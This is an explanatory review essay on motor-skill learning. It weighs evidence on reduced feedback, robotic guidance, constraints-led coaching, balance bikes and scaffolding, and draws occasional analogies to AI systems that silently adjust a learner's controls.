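Marschall and colleagues pooled 40 studies to see whether the reversal holds in general. During practice, the groups with full feedback were ahead by 0.21 standard deviations (95 per cent interval about 0.02 to 0.40). On tests at least 24 hours later, the groups with less feedback were ahead by 0.22 (about 0.01 to 0.43). Both intervals are calculated from the published test statistics. On tests a few minutes after practice, the groups with less feedback were ahead by 0.15, with an interval from slightly below zero to 0.35. The reversal therefore holds on average, but the advantage of less feedback after a day or more is about a third of the one listed for the 1990 study.

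Even that estimate is probably too high, because researchers often leave out the full statistics when a result is not significant, which keeps those studies out of a pooled average. Marschall and colleagues also counted how many studies had significant results in the predicted direction. For performance during practice, 14 of the 25 studies they could include supported the hypothesis, compared with 4 of the 43 they had to exclude. For the later tests, it was 15 of 25 included studies and 4 of 23 excluded ones. This count can understate support for the hypothesis, because a small study can easily miss a real effect, but it applies the same standard to both sets of studies, and the gap between them is large.

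They cite a 1989 paper by Wulf and Schmidt as an example of how the literature overstated its case. The paper reported 23 results, of which six were significant and one supported the reversal effect, but its discussion presented that one result as general support for the effect.

The effect was larger when people practised more than 90 times. Those with less feedback were then ahead by 0.68 standard deviations shortly after practice and by 0.55 a day or more later. That makes sense if reliance takes time to develop, and it would matter for an AI system that somebody uses every day, but the result comes from only about five studies. The effect appeared in laboratory tasks, such as positioning a lever, but not in sports. Marschall and colleagues suggest that a golfer can see where the ball went and learn from that even when nobody comments.

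They also favour a different explanation for part of the pattern, the specificity hypothesis. If people always practise with feedback, the feedback becomes part of the task, so a test without it is somewhat unfamiliar. People who practised with less feedback have already met those conditions. If so, the learners who had full feedback have not failed to learn, and their disadvantage should shrink as they get used to working without it. In most of the conditions where Marschall and colleagues found a reversal, the gap did shrink between the early and late tests.

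Later reviews have weakened the case further. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 75 comparisons with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of reduced feedback on performance during practice, soon afterwards or on delayed tests. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, which was preregistered, drew on 37 studies with 1,145 participants. Less feedback gave an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones, but the difference between the two was not significant (*p* = 0.47). Both teams searched the same databases for much the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

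These null results do not show that the effect is zero, because the experiments are too small to settle the matter. The estimate of 0.21 on delayed tests is almost the same as the 0.22 in the 2007 analysis. The comparisons in McKay and colleagues had about 30 people each. With 15 people in each group, an experiment has roughly an 8 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2, and it would need nearly 800 people in total for an 80 per cent chance. The problem extends beyond feedback. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2022) reanalysed studies of practice conditions that supposedly help by motivating learners. They estimated the average statistical power at 6 per cent and concluded that selective reporting had greatly exaggerated the benefits.

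*Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, a 2024 experiment on balance, shows how hard it is to interpret a single study. People who received feedback on 67 per cent of attempts improved and kept the improvement, while people who received it every time did not improve. The paper presents this as full support for the guidance hypothesis, but people who received feedback on a third of attempts showed no significant change either. These results also compare each group with its own earlier scores, which is a weaker test than comparing the groups with each other.

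The evidence supports only a modest part of the hypothesis. Withholding feedback on many practice attempts doesn't seem, on average, to harm learners' later accuracy. It may help a little, perhaps more after long practice on simple tasks. The evidence does not support a general rule that people who are told their results after every attempt come to depend on being told.

This is not evidence against feedback in general. *Feedback for Promoting Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education* pooled 15 studies with 853 pupils and students and found that feedback improved learning by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no feedback, but the interval of 0.01 to 0.93 leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain.

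### Correction during an attempt

A score given after a movement doesn't change the movement. The learner has already made and felt the error, and can compare that feeling with the score. If a robot pushes the learner's hand back onto the line during the movement, the error is smaller or never happens, and the movement they feel is partly the robot's. An AI system that corrects a joystick signal leaves the hand free, but the person still sees a smaller error or none, and the movement they see is partly the system's.

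Feedback given during a movement can also improve later performance without it, so timing alone does not explain the difference. *More Feedback Is Better than Less* describes people learning to coordinate the joints of an arm while a sound indicated how they were doing. Those who heard the sound on every attempt later reproduced the pattern better without it than those who heard it on half of their attempts. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, 27 people practised a complex task for two days, some with continuous information about when they were applying force. On the third day, without the information, the people who had received it every time outperformed a group that had never received it, and those who had received it half the time fell in between. In both experiments, the learners still had to correct their movements themselves.

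A simple model shows what may go wrong when a machine does it for them. Marchal–Crespo, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Learning a locomotor task*, refer to research that treats errors as a basic signal by which the nervous system adapts. Suppose someone reaches for a target with a consistent error of *b* and after each attempt removes a fraction η of the error they see. If a machine hides a share *g* of the error, they see only (1 − *g*)*b*, and after *n* attempts the error they would make alone is

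*b*ₙ = *b*₀(1 − η(1 − *g*))ⁿ.

With a starting error of 10 centimetres and η at 0.2, ten attempts give these results. The figures are invented.

| Help | Error seen on first attempt | Error seen on tenth attempt | Error afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 cm | 1.3 cm | 1.1 cm |
| Machine hides three-quarters of the error | 2.5 cm | 1.6 cm | 6.0 cm |
| Machine doubles the error | 20 cm | 0.2 cm | 0.1 cm |

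By the tenth attempt, the person helped by the machine appears almost as accurate as the person who practised alone, but without the machine their error is more than five times the other person's. Their own error has still fallen from 10 centimetres to 6, so the loss is visible only in comparison with unaided practice. They would have learned nothing if the machine had hidden the whole error.

The model assumes that the person treats the displayed error as their true error, so it does not describe someone who knows about the correction and allows for it. It also overstates how well error amplification works in general, because with a large enough multiplier the person would overshoot further each time.

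*Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994) directly compared physical guidance with telling people their results. People practised moving to a target with one kind of help, which was either frequent throughout or became rarer as practice went on. Those who had received frequent physical guidance performed worst on the retention test. On a transfer test, both groups with frequent help were the least accurate. The experiment suggests that physical correction is more likely to weaken later performance, and that spacing it out reduces this risk. But it is one experiment in a field of small experiments, and the meta-analyses of feedback frequency cannot confirm it because they mostly cover information, not physical guidance.

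### Robots that reduce or increase errors

Robots can now guide a learner's hand with precise forces, a technique called haptic guidance, and they can just as easily push it the wrong way. *It Pays to Go Off-Track* explains that many trainers prefer to prevent errors because the aim of practice is to perform without them, and because a learner may remember a wrong movement and repeat it.

*Haptic assistance impairs learning* tested this by having people trace a line on a screen 100 times with a stylus attached to a small robot. The robot pulled the cursor towards the line for one group and pushed it away for the other. Some people in each group traced as fast as possible, and the rest aimed to take 25 seconds. The group pushed off the line made more errors during practice, but the group pulled towards it made more errors when tested without the robot after 10 minutes, after 24 hours and on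 a new line.

However, the title is slightly stronger than the design supports. All four groups had either assistance or disturbance, and none practised without them, so assistance may have impaired learning, disturbance may have improved it, or both. *It Pays to Go Off-Track* supports the second possibility, reporting that forces that enlarged errors helped people learn to trace a curve.

More errors can also make practice unpleasant. In *Haptic Error Modulation Outperforms Visual Error Amplification*, people learning an altered way of walking felt less competent during training if they saw their errors exaggerated than if they trained without exaggeration. The feeling disappeared once the exaggeration stopped, and their interest in the task had grown. People trained by a robot that combined guidance with amplification did not feel less competent. A stroke patient who has to exercise for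 months might quit a method that makes them feel incompetent before they benefit from it.

Learners who can choose when to get help often ask for little of it. In *Self-Control of Haptic Assistance for Motor Learning*, 9 of the 14 people who could choose when the robot helped them asked for help in four or fewer practice blocks. The three practice groups did not differ significantly on later tests, but the result was close enough to significance (*p* = 0.074) that a larger experiment might have found a difference.

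### Why beginners may benefit

Guidance does not always weaken learning. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* reports that a joystick guiding children's hands helped them learn to steer a real wheelchair. The same research group found that robotic guidance helped less skilled players learn a pinball game. *Real-time motion force-feedback system with predictive-vision for improving motor accuracy* describes an experiment by Kümmel and colleagues in which a robot taught golf novices when to move their wrists during a swing. The novices still had the timing seven days later.

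These cases all involve timing. A child who keeps hitting the wall after a bend can see that something went wrong but may not know that they turned too late. A force on the joystick at the right moment shows them when to start turning, which they could not easily learn from the error itself. The wheelchair study also cites experiments in which guidance helped people learn the timing of a complicated curve but not its shape. This fits the results for tracing, where people can already see the line and mainly need to learn to stay on it.

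Skilled people seem to gain less from guidance. *Bayesian Estimation of Potential Performance Improvement Elicited by Robot-Guided Training* found that, on average, guidance reduced errors in velocity but not in position. People who started badly improved in both position and timing, while those who started well changed little, presumably because they already had the timing that the guiding force supplies.

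People with a very bad first score tend to do better the second time whatever happens in between, because bad luck contributed to the first score. To show that guidance itself helps beginners, researchers therefore have to compare guided beginners with equally weak beginners who practise alone.

### Steering an airplane that corrects itself

People could feel the corrections from the robots described so far, because the robots pushed on their hands. Corrections on a screen can be harder to notice. *Visual assistance may impede sensorimotor learning during gamified rehabilitation exercises* (2025) examined this kind of help. The researchers, at the University of Minnesota, were interested in games that stroke patients could play at home and that could make weak movements look more successful than they were. Patients might enjoy the exercise more but learn less about controlling their movements.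 The corrections followed a fixed formula and involved no AI, but the setup is similar to an AI system that silently alters the effect of a person's controls.

Twenty-four healthy adults steered a virtual plane through gates by turning their wrist. They held the handle of a rehabilitation robot, which recorded their movements but applied no force. The game had 20 levels of 50 seconds, each with 15 gates. Players earned points for passing through a gate in the right position and at the right angle.

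For half the players, an "attractor" constantly drew the plane towards an ideal path. The strength of the pull was

*f* = *k* × (*d*₁ + (*d* − *d*₂)),

where *d*₁ is the plane's distance from the path, *d* the distance between gates, *d*₂ the distance still to go to the next gate, and *k* a constant. Gates were 15 units apart. A plane one unit off the path therefore felt a pull of *k* just after a gate and 13*k* when it was three units from the next one. The same turn of the wrist could have quite different results depending on where the plane was, which gave players little chance to learn what the turn really did.

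The other half flew in an invisible "tunnel". They had full control until they strayed too far, and then a barrier stopped them. The tunnel narrowed as the plane approached a gate. The researchers expected these players to learn more, because for much of the time the plane followed their wrist movements exactly.

The paper doesn't report what the researchers told players about the assistance before they started. Players could see the ideal path as a faint curve, but nothing on the screen marked the pull or the barrier. After playing, they rated statements such as "Sometimes I felt that there were unseen forces affecting how the plane flew", and few in either group showed a strong awareness of the help. The researchers debriefed them at the end. So most players probably didn't realise how much help they were getting, but the study doesn't establish that the researchers hid it from them.

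The attractor group averaged 877 out of 900 points and the tunnel group 779, and both groups said they enjoyed the game. To measure learning, the researchers tested players before the game and again after a ten-minute break. In one test, the robot turned the player's wrist to two different angles and the player said which was larger. In the other, it turned the wrist by 10 degrees and back, and the player tried to reproduce the angle.

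Neither group improved significantly on either test. The tunnel group became significantly worse at reproducing the angle (*p* = 0.03), contrary to what the researchers expected. This is weak evidence, because four before-and-after comparisons have nearly a one in five chance of producing at least one significant result by accident.

The researchers think the assistance probably interfered with learning, since earlier studies had found improvement after similar training. But they had no group that played without assistance, and they write that including one "would have been wise". Wrist fatigue from the robot's heavy handle may have hidden an improvement, or the game may not train this skill at all. The study was also small. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 128 people to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups.

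In the attractor group, players who were more aware of the help improved less at reproducing the angle, with a correlation of about −0.6. With only 12 players, the true figure could lie almost anywhere between zero and −0.9. It is also unclear which caused which. The attractor pulled harder on planes further off course, so the players who struggled most had the most help to notice.

Both tests measured players' sense of their wrist and neither measured flying, so even a larger study with the missing control group would not have shown whether players had learned to fly better without help. For most players, the amount of correction either fell during the game or showed no clear trend. Where it fell, players were keeping closer to the path themselves, so they may have learned something about steering that the wrist tests could not detect. Testing players on one level with the assistance switched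 off, before and after training, would have shown whether they had learned to steer better.

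## Constraints: how coaches change the task so that the learner finds the skill

When a child learning tennis keeps hitting the ball too flat, a coach can demonstrate a better swing, or raise the net and ask for shots that fly over it like a rainbow. With the net raised, flat shots no longer clear it, and the child has to find a shot that does. Coaches who teach this way want the learner to play better in ordinary matches with a normal net, so their work provides the strongest case that changed surroundings can build a lasting skill. It applies to AI mostly by analogy, because the coach is usually a person and the learner can see the change.

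### Setting limits and letting the learner search

The vocabulary comes from the movement scientist Karl Newell. He argued in 1986 that coordinated movement takes shape within constraints, which are features that limit which actions are possible or worthwhile. Individual constraints belong to the person, such as height, strength and experience. Environmental constraints are conditions that a coach can't easily control, such as gravity, the weather or the size of a crowd. Task constraints include the rules, the equipment, the playing area and the number of players. Coaches mostly change the task because it is the easiest of the three to change.

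Keith Davids, Ian Renshaw and colleagues built the constraints-led approach on this idea. They assume that people with different bodies and experience may need different movements to get the same result. The coach therefore sets limits within which learners can experiment, and judges an attempt by where the ball goes, not by how the swing looks. Traditional coaches often assume that each task has an ideal movement, which they demonstrate for the learner to copy.

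### Learning a forehand without a model to copy

Lee, Chow and colleagues (2014), in *Nonlinear Pedagogy*, compared the two methods by teaching a tennis forehand to girls aged 9 and 10 who had hardly ever held a racket. They randomly assigned 24 girls to one of the methods, and 21 finished. Each girl had eight 15-minute lessons over four weeks and hit 640 balls in all. The same researcher taught both groups.

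The drilled group learned a standard forehand. The teacher demonstrated it at the start of each lesson and again after every 15 strokes, and the girls copied it without a ball. They also heard cues about how to move, such as "Shake hands with racquet".

The teacher never told the other group how to swing. The teacher changed the height of the net, the size of the court, the target areas, the balls and the rackets, and told the girls what the ball should do. For example, they might have to make it fly like a rainbow, or call out a colour and hit the zone of that colour. The teacher scored each girl's last ten strokes in every lesson, and a girl who scored 8 or more moved on to the next goal, so the girls progressed at different speeds. The goals, in order, were getting the ball into court, hitting a target, reaching the baseline and adding topspin.

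A high net and the instruction to hit the ball in a rainbow arc rule out the flat, hard shot. The girl can still choose how she stands, how far back she takes the racket and where she finishes the swing. If the ball hits the net, she sees that the shot failed, but nobody tells her which part of the swing to change.

Four weeks after the last lesson, the girls aimed at three targets in turn, for up to 6 points a shot. The constraints group averaged 1.05 points, up from 0.56 before the lessons, and the drilled group averaged 0.93, up from 0.68. The difference between the groups was not significant, and girls in both still missed most of the time. The drilled girls had much better form by a tennis coach's standards, scoring 12.6 out of 20 against 9.0 for the constraints group, although their score had fallen from 14.6 at the end of the lessons.

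Good form did not guarantee accurate shots. Just after the lessons, one drilled girl scored a perfect 20 for form but 0 for accuracy when aiming at a single target, while the most accurate girl in the constraints group scored only 12 for form. Lee and colleagues also used motion capture to sort the swings into patterns, and found seven in the constraints group and three in the drilled group. They conclude that the constraints group had found a greater variety of workable movements.

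However, the count of three patterns depends heavily on how the number was chosen. The procedure tested every number from 2 to 12 and used the first at which the statistical fit peaked. For the drilled girls, the fit got worse at four patterns, but it was better at every number from five to nine than at three. Choosing the best fit overall would have given at least six patterns, close to the seven in the other group. The ratings of form are better evidence that the two groups swung differently.

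The experiment had only 21 girls, so it could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. It also had no group that took the tests without lessons. It does show that beginners can reach similar accuracy whether or not they are taught a model swing.

### What practice has to keep from the real task

In the tests, Lee and colleagues had a person rather than a machine hit the ball to the girls, so that they could watch the hitter's racket move, as they would in a match. Players use this information to decide when and where to move, and practice that leaves it out may teach an action without the cue that should trigger it.

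In *The Effectiveness of Constraint-led Training on Skill Development in Interceptive Sports*, Newcombe, Roberts and colleagues (2019) call this requirement representative design, a term from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. One of their examples is dribbling a ball around cones. Cones don't lunge or leave gaps as defenders do, so the player practises controlling the ball but not choosing which way to go past a defender. A smaller pitch with real opponents also changes the task, but keeps the information dribblers need.

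Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological readiness mediates performance transfer in constraints-led, game-based basketball training*, describe an exercise that meets this requirement. Players compete three against three in a small space, and whoever has the ball may bounce it only twice before passing or shooting. The limit prevents a player from dribbling past everyone alone, but players still have to work out for themselves whom to pass to, when to pass and where to run next, all against active defenders. Long dribbles are legal and sometimes wise in an ordinary game, so once the limit is removed, players can use them again alongside whatever they learned without them.

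Over eight weeks, one college squad of 24 trained with such games while another squad of 24 practised techniques separately and then played ordinary games. Ma and colleagues then tested both squads in full games under official rules, without the special limits. The constraints-led squad improved more in shooting accuracy, by 0.62 standard deviations, and in assists per turnover, by 0.55. But the researchers did not assign players individually, so other differences between the squads, including their coaches, could have produced the gap. Each squad also played its test games against itself, so bad defending by teammates could have made scoring easier. The researchers ran no later test to see whether the gains lasted.

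### How a constraint differs from guidance

A constraint changes the task but leaves the learner to solve it, while guidance supplies part of the solution. One difference is whether the helper has to know the right answer. A coach can raise a net without knowing which swing will suit a particular child, but a robot that pulls a learner's hand back onto a line has to know where the line is. The robot also hides part of the learner's error, whereas a child who hits a poor shot still sees the ball hit the net.

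This test fails for training wheels, which contain no information about how to balance a bicycle but do much of the balancing. A more reliable test is to list what the finished skill requires and check whether the learner or the help does each part during practice. If the help does something that the learner will later have to do alone, it is guidance.

The word "constraint" can mislead here because it covers both restrictions that supply much of a solution and restrictions that rule one out. *Joint coordination constraints using an upper limb exoskeleton impact novel skill acquisition* describes an experiment in which people learned a virtual version of kendama, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. A wearable robot restricted how their joints moved together. It held some people to their own earlier pattern of movement, some to a pattern taken from a group that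 used a side swing, and some to movements that the side-swing pattern leaves unused. The second group was therefore given much of a solution, while the third had to find a different one.

### Training wheels and balance bikes

A balance bike has no pedals or training wheels. The child pushes along with their feet and lifts them for longer as they gain confidence, so they practise balancing without having to pedal. Training wheels hold the bike upright, so a child can pedal for months without learning to balance.

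*Learning to Cycle* (Mercê, Catela and colleagues, 2025) compared two types of bike in 50 children aged 3 to 7 who couldn't yet cycle. Each child had six sessions on one type and then four on an ordinary bike. Both groups played freely and took part in games, with no detailed instruction in how to ride. To count as cycling independently, a child had to start, ride at least 10 metres and brake without help.

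| Could cycle independently | After balance bikes | After training wheels |
|---|---|---|
| First session on an ordinary bike | 68% | 16% |
| Fourth session on an ordinary bike | 100% | 77% |

(The percentages at the end fit a total of 51 children, not 50, but one child makes little difference to gaps this large.) This comparison is clearer than most in this field because the children were tested on an ordinary bike, which is what they and their parents care about, and both groups had the same number of sessions.

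Even so, the study doesn't isolate the effect of guidance. Each bike lets the child skip part of the skill, and pedalling may be easier to add later than balance. If so, the lesson is to practise the harder part first. The study also had no group that started on an ordinary bike, so training wheels may still be better than no aid.

Mercê and colleagues also cite an earlier retrospective study in which children who went from a balance bike to an ordinary bike could cycle at an average age of 4.2, compared with 6.0 for those who started with training wheels. This gap is harder to interpret because balance bikes became popular only recently, and the average age of learning to cycle has fallen anyway. *Positive skill transfer in balance and speed control from balance bike* reports a fall from 6.2 among people born in 1960–1979 to 5.2 among those born in 2000–2019. Parents who buy a balance bike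 may also start their children earlier.

### A path with one way left

Blocking options is a constraint in Newell's sense, but blocking enough of them leaves the learner nothing to solve. Suppose a walker chooses at random among ten paths, four of which lead to the village. The walker gets there 40 per cent of the time. If a helper closes five of the wrong paths, the walker succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and if the helper leaves only one good path open, the walker always succeeds. The walker doesn't have to learn anything to improve in this way, and one who still chooses at random when the paths reopen will again succeed 40 per cent of the time.

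If a helper fences off every path up a hill but one, a learner who takes that path may remember it and take it again tomorrow, which would pass a retention test. They still won't know how to choose a path on another hill, because the helper did the choosing. But if the path crosses a stream on stepping stones, they have to work out how to cross, and they may get better at that. The same fence can therefore solve one problem for the learner and leave another entirely for them to solve. Hong and colleagues' AI, which blocked the onions so that its partner would use tomatoes, came close to leaving the partner only one option.

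The basketball exercise avoids this problem because the limit on dribbling leaves players several good moves and several bad ones. The limit also removes a move that often works, which forces players to develop others. A helper that removes only mistakes gives the learner less practice in recognising them.

### Smaller rackets and softer balls

A small racket and a soft ball make the game easier, but the child still has to judge the bounce, time the swing and aim. Scaling the game down can also make practice more like adult play, because a full-size court and net are much larger relative to a child than to an adult. When Timmerman and colleagues reduced both for sixteen boys, rallies became faster and closer to those of adults.

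Newcombe and colleagues reprint the abstracts of this and several similar studies. In one by Buszard and colleagues, children tried every combination of three rackets and three balls and hit best with the smallest racket and the softest ball. The soft ball also encouraged them to swing from low to high and hit the ball in front of the body. In a five-week study by Farrow and Reid, beginners with standard balls on a full-size court had fewer chances to hit the ball than beginners on smaller courts, and hit it successfully less often.

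These results mostly describe how children play while they are using small equipment. Hitting more successful strokes should help them learn more, but only a test with ordinary equipment could confirm this. *Task difficulty promotes tactical learning* included later tests, in a task where people intercepted a target on a screen. Some people chose the size of their racket, and for others the size depended on how well they were doing. All the groups improved and kept their accuracy for 30 days, but neither method produced better accuracy than a fixed-size racket.

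Making the equipment harder to use doesn't reliably help either. In a 1998 study by Stretch and colleagues, nine cricketers spent part of their training with a bat only 25 millimetres wide. After five weeks, they did not differ significantly from nine who had trained without it.

### What the reviews can support

Clark, McEwan and Christie (2019), in *The effectiveness of constraints-led training on skill development in interceptive sports*, reviewed 18 studies of sports in which players hit, catch or stop a moving object. They found a positive effect in 77.7 per cent of the studies and recommended the approach, although they rated most of the studies poor in quality.

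Newcombe and colleagues, who include Renshaw and Davids, replied that the review itself was at high risk of bias because it had not checked whether the studies used the constraints-led approach. They write that only two of the 18 studies mention constraints in their abstracts or keywords, but the word appears in six of the abstracts they reprint, though not always in Newell's sense. They also expect a study to use the theory's other terms, which is a poor way to judge whether changing a net or a racket helps learners.

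But their main complaint is fair. In one of the 18 studies, a red patch on a video showed badminton novices which part of an opponent's body to watch. In another, coloured cues showed novice goalkeepers where to look during a penalty kick. Both methods improved anticipation, but they supply part of the solution, so they are guidance. The 77.7 per cent figure therefore combines different kinds of help and doesn't measure how well constraints work.

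A larger review, *The constraint-led approach to enhancing team synergies in sport* (Ramos, Coutinho and colleagues, 2020), found 47 studies of how constraints affect players' coordination, but 45 were cross-sectional and only two followed players over time. The studies typically found that a larger pitch stretches a team's formation, or that players coordinate differently when outnumbered. These are effects on assisted performance, or simply on behaviour, and a team that spreads out on a large pitch may close up again on a small one.

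Ramos and colleagues rated none of the studies as good in quality and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. The results also varied widely, and about 99.7 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The studies used different sports, players and measures, so their results would have differed even if every player were inflexible. Ramos and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the variation supports the theory, which expects players to adapt flexibly.

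*Literature review of empirical studies using constraints led approach for motor learning* found 44 studies of how constraints affect performance and decisions, but only three that compared constraints-led and traditional teaching. It concluded that the evidence is insufficient to say whether the constraints-led approach improves learning or transfer.

More comparisons have since appeared. *The Effectiveness of Linear and Nonlinear Pedagogical Approaches in Team-Invasion Ball Sports* (Bromilow, Milne and colleagues, 2025) found nine comparisons in sports such as soccer and hockey. Of 35 measures of technique, 12 significantly favoured constraints-based teaching and none favoured traditional teaching. If the methods were equally good, only about one of the 35 would significantly favour constraints by chance. However, many of the measures come from the same players, so one chance difference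 between groups can produce several favourable results.

For tactical skills, five of eight measures favoured constraints and one favoured traditional teaching. Bromilow and colleagues first rated this as inconclusive, because 62.5 per cent was below their 66 per cent threshold. When they left out a study at serious risk of bias, the share became four of six and the rating changed to effective. This conclusion is not secure, because it depends on so few results. In the largest study, of 224 pupils playing soccer, those taught through constraints used more types of pass but lost the ball more often.

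Some of the tests may also have been biased against the approach. More than half of the nine studies measured skill with tasks unlike real play, such as dribbling a hockey ball around cones. These tasks would have given players no chance to show that they had learned to read opponents.

The results of one tennis experiment slightly favoured explanation over constraints. In *Smooth operators*, Alali, Carson and Collins (2026) taught 24 Kuwaiti children aged 12 and 13 by demonstration, by demonstration with verbal instructions, or through constraints, and tested retention and transfer. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they hit the ball. Those who had received verbal instructions moved more smoothly than the constraints group and understood the skill better, and 92 per cent of the children preferred that method. With eight children per method, the experiment could have detected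 only a very large difference in results.

### Does varied practice carry over?

A coach who keeps changing the net, ball and target also makes practice more varied, and variety might help by itself. Differential learning takes this idea furthest. Learners receive no corrections and never deliberately repeat a movement. A shot-putter, for example, changes technique on every throw. In theory, learners who try many variants will come across some that suit them. A constraints-led coach varies the task for a purpose, whereas differential learning relies on the variety itself.

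In *An Exploratory Meta-Analytic Review on the Empirical Evidence of Differential Learning*, Tassignon, Verschueren and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments that compared differential learning with other methods. Learners improved more with it, by 0.26 standard deviations at the end of practice (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.42) and by 0.61 on later tests (0.30 to 0.91). The larger advantage on later tests is consistent with the method improving learning.

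But only 12 experiments contributed to the later figure, compared with 27 for the earlier one, so the two averages cover different sets of learners. Tassignon and colleagues found a high risk of bias and call firm conclusions premature. In several experiments, the comparison group received corrections and the differential group did not, so any advantage could come partly from leaving out feedback, which would fit the guidance hypothesis. Too few studies tested transfer for the researchers to pool their results.

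Transfer has received more attention in research on contextual interference, which Shea and Morgan found when people practised arm movements in random order. *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (2024) pooled 34 studies and found that random practice had an advantage of 0.55 standard deviations on transfer tests. The advantage was 0.75 in laboratories, 0.34 and not statistically significant in settings such as sports lessons, and 0.12 among young learners. Ammar, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Contextual Interference*, dispute the methods behind such estimates and say their own meta-analyses do not support a general recommendation of random practice, particularly outside the laboratory.

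The pattern still appears in individual trials. In *Contextual interference effects on volleyball serve acquisition*, students who practised one kind of serve at a time scored highest at the end of training, with 1,307 points against 1,144 for those who practised in random order. On the transfer test, the random-order group did better, with 1,174 points against 951. Varied practice probably helps some adults cope with new versions of a task, but there is little reason to expect it to help much in a children's tennis lesson.

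### What a coach's pupils know

Constraints-led coaches change the task, but they also talk to learners. The girls in Lee and colleagues' experiment were always told what the ball should do. *A simulation-based framework for tracking decision-making development in youth basketball* notes that the approach isn't unguided, and describes coaches who ask players questions instead of giving them answers. More talk isn't always better. *The Role of Instructional Constraints Performed by Coaches on Tactical Behavior* cites a study in which a forceful style of feedback lowered every measure of soccer players' performance in games. But a few words about the goal let learners judge their own attempts, and an AI system that changes the task silently doesn't give learners that information.

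A coach's pupils also know that they are training, and have usually agreed to it. Basketball players who are allowed only two bounces in an exercise know that the rule won't apply in a match. They can think about its purpose, and they know to dribble freely again when the exercise ends. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested whether this knowledge matters, because everyone they taught had it.

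A system that doesn't explain its changes might still teach something, since a player can see where the ball lands. Suppose a tennis video game raises the net without telling the player whenever they hit too flat. The player may well learn to hit high, arcing shots. But if they believe the net has always been that height, they have no reason to wonder what the arcs are for. When they play with an ordinary net, they may keep hitting high balls that give the opponent plenty of time to reach them.

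## Scaffolding: help fitted to the learner and then withdrawn

Educational psychologists use the term scaffolding for support that a helper fits to a learner's present ability and withdraws as the ability grows. A coach who raises the net for a child, for example, has to judge how high that child needs it and eventually lower it, because otherwise the child learns to play over a raised net. Most research on scaffolding concerns human tutors and so bears on AI only by analogy. More recently, engineers have built scaffolding into software that shares control of a simulated car with the driver, and have tested what drivers can do once the software stops helping. These tests are direct evidence about a machine that alters the effect of a person's controls, though they are small and short.

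### What makes help a scaffold

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) introduced the term "scaffolding" in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* to describe how a tutor helped young children build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. They meant a process that lets a novice do something "beyond his unassisted efforts". *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six things such a tutor does: win the child's interest, cut the number of steps, keep the child working towards the goal, point out where the child's work differs from the solution, limit frustration, and demonstrate an ideal version of the solution.

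Several of these are familiar from other kinds of help. Cutting the number of steps is much like setting a constraint, and a demonstration is ordinary teaching. Help becomes scaffolding through the way the tutor adjusts it. In *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, van de Pol and colleagues identify three marks of scaffolding. The help is contingent on how the learner is doing now, it fades over time, and responsibility passes to the learner. Taking responsibility involves more than doing the physical work. A child who places every block but looks up each time for the tutor's approval has not yet taken over the checking.

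In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) argues that support counts as scaffolding only if it fades. Pea calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence", because the person and the tool do the job together and nobody expects the person to manage alone. The to-do list that awards points for valuable tasks would count as distributed intelligence for a user who never stops using it. Pea does not treat this as a failure, since people could not do many modern activities without computers, and in those cases the support cannot fade. A permanent aid is a problem when its designers promised that it would teach a skill.

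One of Pea's examples is a program that makes pupils label their notes on animal videos as either observations or interpretations, so their finished work always contains the distinction. Pea asks whether pupils would make this distinction without the program, or whether they are only "parroting" a scientific form. That is the same question as whether the cook will still plate first when nobody moves the plate. Not everyone accepts Pea's strict definition, and a chapter called *Scaffolding* lists the need for fading among the field's current debates.

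### The zone of proximal development

To fit help to a learner, a tutor needs some idea of what the learner is ready for. Most accounts now use the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with guidance from an adult or in collaboration with more capable peers. Suppose two children can each build a tower of four blocks alone, but with hints one manages five and the other nine. They would score the same on an ordinary test, but Vygotsky considered the level they reach with help more relevant to teaching.

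This only works if the child does the building. If an adult places the blocks, a finished nine-block tower isn't evidence that the child can build one. Children also seem to learn poorly when taught that way. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which young children learned most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

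### A famous rule fails its retest

In 1978, David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton turned contingency into a rule that tutors could follow, taking more control after a child failed and less after the child succeeded. They compared it with three less responsive ways of teaching the same construction task. Children taught by the rule did far better on their own afterwards. But the experiment had only 32 children, eight for each method, and Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, puts the reported effects at 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. An effect of 3.25 would place the typical child taught by the rule above more than 99.9 per cent of those taught another way, which is hard to believe of any teaching method.

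Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds in *What it takes to tutor*, a preregistered study. They randomly assigned each child to demonstration, verbal instruction, an alternation of the two, or the contingent rule, then tested the children's independent performance. The rule gave no advantage. According to Hendrick, results for the other three methods were close to those of 1978, but the original eight children taught by the rule had attempted the task far more often than their modern counterparts. A few unusually keen children in such a small group could account for that difference.

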